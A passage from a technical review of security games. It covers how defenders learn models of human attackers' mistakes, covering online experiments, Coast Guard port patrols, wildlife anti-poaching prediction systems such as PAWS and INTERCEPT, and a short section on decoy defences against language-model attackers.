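Here α is the learning error from the PAC theorems, and b measures how far even the best response function in the defender's family is from the attacker's true behaviour. K and K′ limit how quickly the true and learned responses change with coverage. The distance r is small only if the record includes enough coverages close to both the true optimum and the one she chose. Collecting more attacks reduces α but not b. Even with α and r at zero, b = 0.001 gives Δ = 0.1, and the guarantee still allows a shortfall of 0.28.

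## Experiments with people in the attacker's role

The theorems on learning assume that the attacker's choices follow a known formula, at least approximately. Only experiments can show whether a defender gains by fitting such a formula to real people's choices. Most of the evidence comes from online games designed at the University of Southern California.

### Eight gates and three guards

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested defences built on several models of human error in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), and Yang and colleagues enlarged the experiment in a 2013 study. Their game, The Guards and the Treasure, imitates the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. A player sees eight gates, knows that three have guards behind them, and chooses one to open. The screen shows the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward if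 there is none and the penalty if there is one. One gate had a guard 59% of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth about 1.5 points on average. Few real attackers know their odds and payoffs this precisely, so the game captures errors of judgement but not errors caused by poor information.

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received 50 cents plus a cent per point, and the average bonus for 40 games was $1.45. A typical game had less than four cents at stake, so players had little reason to work out expected values. Between 80 and 91 people played each combination of seven sets of payoffs and ten defences. They learned their results only at the end, so they could not use them to adjust their play.

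The defences included maximin, DOBSS and COBRA. DOBSS computes the strong Stackelberg strategy. COBRA, the best performer in earlier experiments, guards against whichever of the attacker's nearly optimal choices is worst for the defender. The learned defence was the best response to a quantal attacker. Yang and colleagues estimated this attacker's λ at 0.55 from a separate group of players and also tried 0.76, a value fitted to data from an earlier experiment.

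With either λ, the quantal defence earned significantly more on average than maximin for all seven sets of payoffs, and significantly more than DOBSS for six. It beat COBRA for five. COBRA lost points, for example, at a gate where the attacker could gain 1 point or lose 10. Given those payoffs, COBRA's model ruled out an attack there, so the gate was covered at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points whenever no guard was there.

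The quantal model predicted individual choices no better than perfect rationality did, because both models always give the same gate as the most likely choice. About two-thirds of players chose a different one. But the quantal model was much better at predicting the proportion of players who would choose each gate, and the defender gained by knowing roughly how often each mistake would happen. The distance between predicted and actual proportions (the square root of the summed squared differences) was about 0.22 for the quantal model and 0.76 for perfect rationality.

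Maximin still generally had the best worst-case result against individual players, and DOBSS had one of the poorest. The quantal defence was in between. It was also weak where it left a valuable gate almost unguarded. In two further sets of payoffs, the defender would lose at least 6 points if the least covered gate was attacked, and more than 10% of players attacked it. A variant that gives extra weight to the least covered gate did significantly better in both.

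### Limiting the damage without a model

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced a defence that needs no data on the attacker's mistakes. Its algorithm, MATCH, plans for an attacker who chooses his best target, but limits how much the defender loses if he chooses another. For each point he loses by deviating, she may lose at most β points. At β = 0 she gets the maximin guarantee. When β is very large, the limit has no effect and she plays the strong Stackelberg strategy. Pita and colleagues set β to 1 throughout.

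In the game with one guard and two targets, suppose the guard is at A with probability c. An attacker who hits B instead of A gives up 3(1 − c) − c, or 3 − 4c, and the defender loses an extra c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. With β = 1, MATCH requires 2c − 1 to be no more than 3 − 4c, so c can be at most 2/3. At that coverage she loses 0.33 to a perfectly rational attacker and 0.67 in the worst case. Against quantal attackers with λ = 1 and λ = 10 she loses about 0.473 and 0.345. Both losses are within 0.005 of the best she could do if she knew λ, so in this game a record of his attacks would give her almost no improvement.

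Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal defence in the eight-gate game. They used 104 sets of payoffs, 100 of them new, and 363 people played 8,823 games. Each player received $1.50 plus 15 cents a point on a small sample of games, chosen after play to encourage players to take every game seriously. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious choice in two test games. In the 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH earned significantly more in 42 and the quantal defence in 6.

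The fitted model was not very accurate, and a goodness-of-fit test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases. To check whether a poor λ was the cause, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the 42 cases that MATCH had won, fitted a new λ to each, and had 41 people play them. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a λ learned in one game may be useless in another. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and lost none, and the test rejected the quantal model in every case. Choosing only games that MATCH had already won biased the comparison in its favour, but fitting λ to each game should have removed MATCH's advantage if λ were the only problem.

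### Changing what the attacker is assumed to want

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, introduced subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). The weighted sum that replaces the attacker's expected utility from target t is

Û_t = w₁x_t + w₂R_t + w₃P_t

where x_t is the coverage, R_t the reward for a successful attack and P_t the penalty for a failed one, written as a negative number. He then chooses among targets by the quantal response formula with λ set to 1.

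The change looks odd because it adds a probability to payoffs instead of multiplying them. Under expected utility, extra coverage matters most where the reward and penalty are large, whereas in SUQR it has the same effect at every target. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb like this.

The defender fits the weights by maximum likelihood. If N_t players attacked target t, she maximises

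log L = Σ_t N_t log q_t

where q_t is the probability that the model gives to target t. If N is the total number of attacks, the slope of this function with respect to w₁ is Σ N_t x_t − N Σ q_t x_t. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the model's predicted average coverage of attacked targets equals the average in the data. The same holds for reward and penalty. The function is concave, with a single peak, so a standard solver finds the best weights without the repeated restarts that the search for a coverage needs.

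Nguyen and colleagues obtained weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty from the choices of 33 people who had played ten of Pita's games. Raising a gate's coverage by 0.1 therefore cuts its odds of attack by about 63%, and offsetting that would take 2.7 more points of reward. When they tested the models on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions were consistent with the players' choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the formula lowered SUQR's figure to 44%.

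They then compared MATCH with the best response to SUQR. The table shows their results beside Pita's and gives the number of payoff sets in which one defence earned significantly more than the other.

| Learned defence | Attackers | Learned defence better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Quantal response, λ refitted | Online workers, 8 targets | 0 | 7 | 8 |
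| SUQR | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR, weights from online workers | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, weights from 8-target games | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, weights refitted | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

At least 45 online workers played each game in the main comparison, for $1 plus a bonus for doing well. SUQR had the higher average in 16 of the 22 sets of payoffs, but in half of those it led by less than 0.4 points, in games where payoffs run from −10 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues also chose payoffs for which the competing algorithms produced different coverages, so the defences would probably be harder to tell apart in a typical game.

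When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the fitted utility function and used the fitted model to choose β, SUQR's lead shrank to 5 wins against 3. The data had therefore helped both SUQR, which assumes the model is exact, and MATCH, which allows for deviations from it.

The 27 intelligence experts were current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. Their choices were somewhat more rational than those of the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. SUQR earned more than DOBSS in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly more in 19, even though its weights came from online workers. This is good evidence that the Stackelberg defence is weak against experts as well as online workers. But the experts were choosing among numbered gates with the odds on the screen, and a team that spends months on a real attack has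 more time to find its best option.

### Training for the defender's result

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a defence partly because errors of the same size can lead to very different losses. In the two-target game, the attacker values A and B in the ratio 0.75 to 0.25. If the defender estimates 0.80 and 0.20, she covers A too heavily, and a perfectly rational attacker switches to B, so she loses 0.80. If she estimates 0.70 and 0.30, he attacks A and she loses 0.30.

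As a remedy, Perrault and colleagues propose training the model on the defender's expected result, an approach known as decision-focused learning. At each step, a neural network predicts how attractive the targets are, a solver finds the best coverage for that prediction, and the program estimates how well the defender would have done with that coverage. To adjust the network so that this result improves, the program has to calculate how a small change in the prediction would alter the solver's answer. This is hard because the solver's problem isn't convex, so Perrault and colleagues replace it near the solution with a simpler quadratic problem.

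Earnings under the new coverage are also hard to estimate, because the recorded attacks were made under the old coverage. SUQR makes an estimate possible because its utility is a sum, so the effect of coverage can be separated from the rest. Subtracting the effect of a target's old coverage from the logarithm of its share of attacks gives the target's appeal up to a constant. The program can then add the effect of the new coverage and recalculate the shares. This would fail with a perfectly rational attacker, because his attacks would reveal only his favourite target.

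Perrault and colleagues tried the decision-focused method on attacks by Nguyen's players, from 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24. They compared it with a network trained for accuracy and tuned for small samples, and varied the number of attacks per training game. With 8 targets, the decision-focused network's advantage peaked at 28%, with five attacks per game. With 24 targets, it peaked at 66%, with one attack per game. The differences were statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. With 8 targets, the decision-focused network did worse when it had fewer than ten training games.

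Its predictions were 2–20% worse than the other network's in cross entropy, the usual measure of accuracy. In simulations, its errors were smaller at the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger elsewhere. The weakness of the test with human data is that nobody attacked the new coverages. Perrault and colleagues calculated the results from a SUQR model fitted to the test games, so the gains depend on how well that model describes the way people would have reacted.

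The small amount of human data also limits how flexible a model can be. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) trained a network that assumes no particular form of error, but it used 5,000 examples per game, all from simulated attackers.

### Five rounds with the same poachers

In all of these games, a player's choice had no effect on the defences they met later. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), studied what happens when the defender keeps learning from the same people. Their players read about the hardships of a poacher's life and then placed a snare in a park of 25 cells, where nine rangers each guarded one cell. A map showed the probability that each cell had a ranger in it. The park held 96 hippopotamuses, arranged in one of four ways.

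Each group played five rounds over about two weeks. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and on average 38 finished. Participants received 50 cents a round, $2.50 for completing all five and a bonus for successful poaching, for an average total of $7.60. Every defence began with maximin because there was no record to learn from. The learning algorithms refitted their models after each round.

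Ordinary SUQR broke down at once. After the first round in one park, the fitted weight on coverage was +2.876, as though poachers liked rangers. Kar and colleagues prove that the best response to a positive weight is to leave the same cells unguarded every day. They blame the formula's treatment of probability, and replace coverage p with a perceived coverage

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ come from the data. With the fitted values from one group, δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, people treat a 25% chance of meeting a ranger as about 17% and a 75% chance as about 87%. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risk, has the opposite pattern, in which small probabilities loom large. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports weighting that contradicts prospect theory.

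The positive weight may have another cause. Maximin puts more rangers where there are more animals, so coverage and reward rise together in first-round data. This makes it hard to separate attraction to animals from tolerance of rangers when fitting the model. The weight on reward was negative, which makes no sense for a poacher but is a common result of this problem.

Even with perceived coverage, SUQR did badly in the second round. In the park with most of its animals near the edges, it earned the defender −5.26, while maximin earned −0.18. Two variants also did significantly worse than maximin in that round. One fitted separate weights for each attack, and the other prepared for the worst of the weights seen so far. The first, which had been the basis for the ranger-patrol system PAWS, did worst of all the defences across the five rounds. SUQR later improved and overtook maximin in total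 earnings in one park, but only by the fifth round. No other variant caught up with maximin in either of the two parks that Kar and colleagues discuss in detail.

They attribute the early losses to a lack of variety in the record, not a lack of attacks. The first round had shown players only one coverage, the situation Sinha and colleagues warn about in their theoretical work. SUQR's results improved as later rounds exposed players to more levels of coverage. For wildlife, an early loss on this scale could be permanent, because a round may last months and the animals may not recover.

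Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, also allows for people's reactions to their results. Among players who had succeeded in one round, about 75% chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP therefore gives each kind of cell a score A, the average over past rounds of successes minus failures, divided by attacks. Its utility is

(1 − dA)w₁f(x) + (1 + dA)w₂φ + (1 + dA)w₃P + (1 − dA)w₄D

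where φ is the number of animals, P the penalty and D the distance from the poacher's starting point. Past success makes rangers and distance count for less and animals for more. For cells unlike any the players had seen, SHARP borrows scores from the five most similar ones.

The factor d keeps the model from reacting too strongly to early results. It is 1/4 after the first of five rounds, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. In one worked example with d = 1/4, the utility of a cell where every past attack had succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.855, which roughly triples its odds of attack. When Kar and colleagues set d to 1 from the start, SHARP still beat SUQR but did significantly worse than the version in which d rose gradually.

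SHARP earned −0.10 in the round where SUQR earned −5.26, and it consistently outperformed the other defences, including maximin. So a learned defence can beat a fixed one from the second round, but only one of the four learned defences in this experiment did. Its margin over maximin in that round was small compared with the losses of the other three.

The players had almost no reason to mislead the defender. Each supplied about one-fortieth of the data, so a player who passed up a good cell in round two would barely change the fitted weights and would share any benefit with the rest of the group. A poaching gang that lays most of the snares in a park would have more reason to do so, because it would supply most of the data and keep most of the benefit.

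### Fitting a model to one attacker

More recent work tries to track individual attackers. In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Gonzalez (2020) used an insider-attack game in which people attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would. A cognitive model reproduced their behaviour by assuming that people judge each option by what happened in similar situations they remember. Gonzalez proposes feeding an attacker's experiences into the model as they occur and using its predictions to decide when to send that attacker a deceptive signal.

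*Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes a direct test of this kind of defence. Groups of 40 online players each attacked one of four computer defenders. One defender used a fixed strategy and another used the optimal mixed strategy from game theory. The other two used a cognitive model to trace the player's choices, and one of them also kept adjusting the model's parameters. Players earned 50 cents plus 5 cents a win, up to $3. The adaptive defenders learn about a player only from his own choices, so he has far more to gain from feigned behaviour than a poacher in Kar's game does.

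The GAMBiT experiments, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used fewer participants but a more realistic task. In each, 19 or 20 people spent two eight-hour sessions breaking into a simulated company network. They had broad goals, such as stealing data, but no table of payoffs. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) used a language model to turn the raw records into sequences of actions and estimated how strongly each attacker avoided options with unknown odds. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) looked for caution about losses in attackers' notes, partly through the methods they used to keep access to a machine.

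*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports attempts to exploit such tendencies with planted triggers. One trigger changed a command so that it closed the attacker's session, and the researchers counted how often he logged back in. The paper leaves personalised models and automatic choice of defences to future work. These studies suggest that a defender could measure an attacker's habits without knowing his payoffs, but they do not compare a best response to those habits with an equilibrium defence.

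In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 online players defended a computer network against a learning program. They were more likely to protect the same machine again after a success than after a failure, much as Kar's poachers returned to cells like those where they had succeeded. The study's automated defenders did not show this habit, so a model like SHARP, which relies on it, may need changes when the attacker is a program.

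### Language models as attackers

Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, had language models play a one-shot zero-sum game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models' payoffs depended on their assigned personalities and the information they had about the number of rounds. The researchers also measured how much behaviour changed with the language of the prompt. A defender who fits a quantal response model to one such agent therefore can't assume that the fit will hold if the prompt changes.

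Other experiments have tested decoys, meaning fake machines or files meant to waste an attacker's time. *Perry* (2025) tested an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model far behind those of late 2026. The attacker stole data in two of ten trials on an undefended network and in none of ten against each of three decoy schemes. That difference could easily be chance. The stronger evidence for decoys is that the attacker sent them about 90% of its commands. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that identifies an attacking agent and sends all its later requests, including working exploits, to an isolated copy of the service.

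Both defences exploit an agent's tendency to trust what it finds, but neither experiment compares a defence based on a model fitted to past attacks with an equilibrium strategy. A researcher could run such a test quickly by making the same language model attack thousands of times under many different coverages, whereas Kar and colleagues needed weeks to collect five rounds from about 40 people. The data would describe only that language model under those prompts, and a real attacker could change either.

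## Field deployments and records of real attacks

The US Coast Guard and park rangers in Africa and Asia have used models of attacker error outside the laboratory. The Coast Guard protects ports against terrorist attacks, which are too rare to provide much data. The rangers have years of poaching records, but these omit any snares the rangers didn't find.

### PROTECT

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a program that schedules its patrols, in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, then extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) write in *PROTECT* that, to the best of their knowledge, the program is the first real-world use of quantal response.

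A contracted risk-analysis firm valued each target in the Port of Boston by the economic damage and loss of life an attack would cause. PROTECT groups nearby targets into nine patrol areas and lists every route that starts and ends at the base within a time limit. Crews can check each area quickly or thoroughly. A thorough check is more likely to stop an attack but leaves less time for other areas. In one example, a check stops an attack half the time, and the defender gains 150 if it does and loses 50 if it does not, so her expected payoff when that target is attacked is 50.

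The number of possible routes grows rapidly with the length of the patrol. PROTECT therefore merges routes that include the same checks in a different order, and drops any route that another matches or beats at every target. For 90-minute patrols, this cuts memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes. The program then calculates how likely each remaining route should be in order to do best against a quantal attacker, and draws each patrol and its start time at random.

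PROTECT assumes an attacker with λ = 1.5, a value the Coast Guard did not estimate from attacks. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 nearly always picks the same target, while one with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random. Coast Guard experts recommended considering a broad range of values, so An and colleagues treated everything from 0.5 to 4 as possible. They computed the best defence for various values of λ and tested each defence against attackers from the whole range. The defence for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff. PROTECT's defence is therefore a best response to an assumed attacker, and the assumption has not been tested against any later record of attacks.

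An and colleagues modelled the port as a zero-sum game, in which the equilibrium defence is also the maximin defence. In their simulations, the quantal defence earned more than the equilibrium defence throughout the range from 0.5 to 4, though it cannot do better against a perfectly rational attacker.

The maximin guarantee assumes that crews carry out the schedule exactly. An and colleagues also ran simulations in which the coverage of each target could differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2, as might happen when a boat is called away. The quantal defence then did better than the equilibrium defence at every λ they tested, from 0 to 6. An equilibrium defence usually leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender, so a random error is likely to reduce the coverage of at least one of them, whereas the quantal defence typically has only one worst target.

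The Coast Guard's evaluation in Boston compared patrols before and after PROTECT. Before, crews made many patrols on one day of the week and few on another, and did not consistently visit the most valuable areas more often. Afterwards, no day had unusually few patrols, and crews visited the most valuable areas more often all week. An equilibrium schedule would probably have had the same effect, since it also randomises and favours valuable targets.

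A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, which had no documented reports before. But the mock attackers had also improved the crews' guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedule may not explain the whole change. The evaluation did not measure how many attacks PROTECT prevented, and it compared PROTECT's schedules with ones made by people, not with an equilibrium defence.

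### From ranger records to patrol routes

Poachers are easier to learn about than terrorists. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers attack often, spend little time watching the defender, and leave more data. The best-known system that uses this data is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS). According to Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data*, parks in Uganda and Malaysia used an early version based on SUQR, with weights learned from past records. Nguyen and Sinha note in *The Art of Manipulation* (2022) that PAWS repeatedly refits its model, which leaves it open to feigned behaviour.

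*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that replaces SUQR with general-purpose machine learning. Rangers carry GPS devices and record animals, camps, snares and spent cartridges. They upload these records to SMART, a database that more than 800 protected areas use. The devices typically record a position only every half hour, so the program joins successive positions to estimate how far rangers walked in each part of the park.

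The program divides the park into one-kilometre-square cells and time into three-month periods. Each entry in its data covers one cell in one period and lists fixed features such as slope, animal density and distance to the nearest river, road and village. It also lists the distance rangers patrolled in the cell during the previous period, since those patrols may have deterred poachers. An entry is labelled positive if rangers found signs of poaching and negative if they did not. The program trains a model on three years of entries and uses it to predict the next year's labels. Older data help less, because ranger numbers and the prices of illegal goods change.

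For each cell v, the model produces a curve g(c), the probability that rangers will find poaching if they patrol c kilometres there. It also gives an uncertainty score ν(c) between 0 and 1. The planner values a patrol of the cell at

U(c) = g(c) − βg(c)ν(c)

where β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the planner avoids uncertain predictions. Suppose β = 1. A cell with a 30% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth 0.15, less than a cell with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1, which is worth 0.18. The planner then searches for routes from a patrol post and back that have the highest total value. To make this manageable, it replaces each curve with a series of straight segments.

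Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average, a figure they calculated rather than measured on patrols. They scored the cautious plan and the ordinary plan with the formula above. The cautious plan is chosen to maximise that formula, so it was bound to score at least as well.

The planner also simplifies the poachers' response by assuming that each cell has its own poacher, who decides only whether to attack there. It therefore doesn't account for patrols driving poachers into neighbouring cells. Rangers score 1 for each attack they detect, so a plan that deterred every poacher in the park would score zero.

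### What rangers miss

Rangers learn only about places they visit, and even there they overlook well-hidden snares. A negative entry may mean there was no poaching or that nobody noticed it. In six years of records from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, only 155 of 43,269 entries (0.36%) are positive, compared with 14.3% in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park. Srepok's rangers travel by motorbike, which makes snares easier to miss.

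Suppose two cells both contain snares in 30% of months. Rangers find the snares 80% of the time in the first cell, which they patrol heavily, and 20% of the time in the second, which they patrol lightly. They would then record poaching in 24% of months in the first cell and 6% in the second. A model that treats missed snares as absent would predict poaching four times as often in the first cell. If rangers used that prediction to plan patrols, they would return to the first cell and find more snares, which would seem to confirm it.

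Xu and colleagues reduce this bias by training several models, each on a different selection of the data. Each selection keeps every positive entry, because a snare proves that poaching took place, but leaves out negative entries from cells where rangers patrolled less than some minimum distance. This raised the models' AUC by 0.1 on average. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive entry above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

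CAPTURE, an earlier model related to SUQR, instead estimates both the probability of an attack and the probability that rangers detect it. These are hard to separate because if rangers find poaching on 10% of visits, poachers may be active in every cell and usually go undetected, or active in 10% of cells and always be detected. Repeated visits to the same cell can help distinguish these cases if the poaching continues between visits. Two visits would both find signs of poaching 1% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

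*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) found that CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80% of cells in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. CAPTURE could still predict what rangers would observe reasonably well, because its low detection rate offset the excess attacks. The paper's own system, INTERCEPT, uses decision trees, which classify cells through a series of simple questions about their features. On the park's records it performed 3.5 times as well as CAPTURE. The researchers removed about 10% of the test data because it contradicted the training data, which probably made all the models look better than they were.

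INTERCEPT, which uses simple decision trees, predicted real poaching better than a model built on behavioural game theory. It combines all the years of training data and marks a cell as attackable if rangers ever found poaching there, which produces a map of the places poachers like. To best-respond, a defender also needs to know how poachers would react if she changed her patrols.

A single model for a whole park also combines poachers with different habits. In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017) divided the Queen Elizabeth area into 22 clusters and fitted separate parameters to each. Their complex model needed so much data that they used it only in the 15% of clusters with the most findings per kilometre, and used decision trees in the rest. Even one cluster may contain several poachers, and their average behaviour can change when rangers arrest one of them.

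Patrols affect the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that more patrols in one cell reduce poaching there but shift some of it to neighbouring cells. Rangers also patrol more where they already expect poachers, so patrols can seem to attract poaching, as they did in the online poaching game.

### What the field tests found

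The first test of INTERCEPT lasted one month in Queen Elizabeth National Park. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that rangers went to two predicted hotspots that they had not often patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. Their rate of findings was ten times the historical average. The test had no control group, so Xu and colleagues consider it inconclusive.

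Gholami and colleagues then ran a controlled test in the wider Queen Elizabeth area, which covers about 2,520 square kilometres. Over five months, rangers walked about 452 kilometres in 27 areas. They found over three times as much snaring activity in the areas with high predicted risk as in the others, and twelve times as much per kilometre walked, which implies that they walked roughly four times as far in the low-risk areas. Xu and colleagues point out that only 9% of the areas in this test were high-risk, so the twelvefold ratio depends on a small part of the park.

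In their own tests, Xu and colleagues used three risk levels and places with little previous patrolling, and did not tell rangers each place's risk level. The tests in Murchison Falls, which covers about 5,000 square kilometres, lasted five months. Those in Srepok, which covers about 4,300 square kilometres, ran from December 2018 to March 2019. The table gives the results of three of the four trials. The counts are of cells with signs of poaching, not individual snares, and the last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

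| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells with poaching / cells patrolled | Distance (km) | Km per cell | Cells with poaching per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 / 18 | 71.6 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| | Medium | 5 / 21 | 31.9 | 1.5 | 1.57 |
| | Low | 2 / 10 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 1.59 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 / 36 | 197.4 | 5.5 | 0.86 |
| | Medium | 7 / 34 | 83.4 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
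| | Low | 1 / 13 | 45.1 | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 / 42 | 103.8 | 2.5 | 1.35 |
| | Medium | 5 / 40 | 111.4 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| | Low | 0 / 36 | 84.1 | 2.3 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues compare the share of patrolled cells in which rangers found poaching. The high-risk group had the highest share in every trial, and the differences were statistically significant. But in Murchison Falls, rangers walked further in each high-risk cell, which gave them more chances to find poaching. Per kilometre walked, they found the least poaching in the high-risk group in the first trial, and about as much as in the medium-risk group in the second.

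The comparison per kilometre has the opposite bias. A cell counts once no matter how many snares it contains, so walking further in it after the first find adds distance but doesn't raise the count. The Murchison tests are therefore only modest evidence for the model.

Srepok's first trial is much more convincing because rangers covered a similar distance per cell at all three risk levels. In the second trial, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells.

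During the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. This doesn't show that the model made the rangers several times as effective, because the sanctuary had more than twice as many of them as in 2016, and they were visiting places they had rarely patrolled, where snares may have been accumulating.

Tests in north-east China also show how much raw snare counts can vary. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers found 22 snares in two days in October 2017. Over the following winter, they made 34 patrols guided by the same kind of model and found only seven snares. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to a government crackdown on poaching. A drop in findings could therefore mean that the model failed or that there was less poaching.

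Success with snares may not carry over to other crimes. SMART describes taking PAWS to a reserve in Belize where the main threats are illegal logging and hunting with firearms.

### Recent prediction models

Kong and colleagues' 2025 model, WildFlow, starts with a simple linear prediction of poaching risk. A neural network then adjusts the prediction for each cell using information about neighbouring cells. A separate component estimates the chance that rangers will detect poaching on each visit.

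WildFlow was tested on old records from high-risk parts of Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth. It was scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and high for one that identifies most of the cells with recorded poaching and raises few false alarms. WildFlow averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, compared with 0.384 and 0.186 for the best alternatives. The best alternative in Queen Elizabeth was a linear model, so more complex methods still gain only a little from such small and noisy records.

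Without the detection component, WildFlow did worse in all five test years in Murchison Falls. In 2021, for example, its score fell from 0.423 to 0.290. Some of this drop may have little to do with finding hidden poaching, because the test measures how well the model predicts what rangers found, and the detection component uses the distance they patrolled that month.

Kong and colleagues plan field trials in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. Rangers will not know the predicted risk levels and will patrol about equally at each level, which should avoid the problem in the earlier Murchison tests. The main measure will be snares found per kilometre.

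*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) goes further towards a learned defence by modelling how poachers respond to different patrols, then using the model to plan randomised patrols that poachers cannot easily anticipate. Its evidence from real poaching data is about how accurate its forecasts are.

### From finding snares to reducing poaching

Finding more snares in areas predicted to be high-risk than in those predicted to be low-risk supports the model's predictions. It does not show that a learned defence is better than an equilibrium defence, because none of these field tests included patrols based on an equilibrium strategy. An earlier trial, described by Gholami and colleagues, came somewhat closer to testing patrol plans. Critchlow and colleagues chose three areas of Queen Elizabeth for patrols intended to find more illegal activity per kilometre, and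 detection rose significantly in two of them. This trial also tested the detection of poaching and included no equilibrium defence.

The number of snares found is also a poor measure of how much poaching takes place. Suppose a park contains 1,000 snares and rangers find 30% of them. A new patrol plan raises the detection rate to 60%, and poachers respond by setting half as many. The rangers find 300 snares in both cases, but the number left in the park falls from 700 to 200.

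*Predicting snaring hotspots in Murchison Falls, Uganda*, which describes a project that won funding in 2025, reports that the park still has thousands of snares. This is not evidence that PAWS failed, because there is no comparable count from before the 2017 tests and no account of how rangers used its predictions afterwards.

A direct comparison would assign learned and equilibrium patrol plans at random to similar areas. Separate survey teams would then search for remaining snares with the same effort in every area. The areas would need to be far enough apart that poachers who left one did not move to another.

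## Simulations and tournaments in which the learned model is wrong

A computer can compare a learned defence with an equilibrium defence in hours instead of seasons. The researcher also knows exactly how the attacker behaves, and can therefore measure how much the defender loses when her model of the attacker is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from poker and rock-paper-scissors, and a recent study adds decoys on computer networks. In all of these, the defender's model is wrong because she has too little data, unrepresentative data or the wrong formula, not because the opponent tries to mislead her.

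### What an honest mistake costs

In the two-target game, where the attacker hits A 80% of the time out of habit, the defender can hedge by guarding A all day with probability w and playing maximin otherwise, choosing at random each day. This raises her coverage of A to 0.5 + 0.5w. Her expected loss is 0.5 − 0.3w if the model is right, and 0.5 + 0.5w if the attacker always hits B.

Most honest mistakes do her much less harm than that worst case. If his true probability of hitting A is h, her expected loss is 0.5 − (h − 0.5)w. At h = 0.6 she still beats maximin, though by only a third of the margin she expected. She does worse than maximin only if h is below one half, which means she has mistaken his favourite target. An attacker with no preference would hit A at least eight times in ten about 5% of the time, so a short record can produce this mistake by chance, but a record of 80 hits in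 100 almost never would.

A long record of attacks doesn't correct the defender's model if some attacks are more likely to be recorded than others, as happens when rangers miss snares. Suppose the defender hears of every attack on A but only a fifth of those on B. If 80% of the recorded attacks hit A, the attacker actually hits A 44% of the time. If she guards only A, she loses an average of 0.56 per attack instead of the 0.20 she predicts.

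Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, analyses this problem in poker, where a player who folds never shows his cards. If a program models its opponent only from hands in which he showed his cards, its estimate of the probability of action a approaches

p(a) × P(cards shown | a) / P(cards shown)

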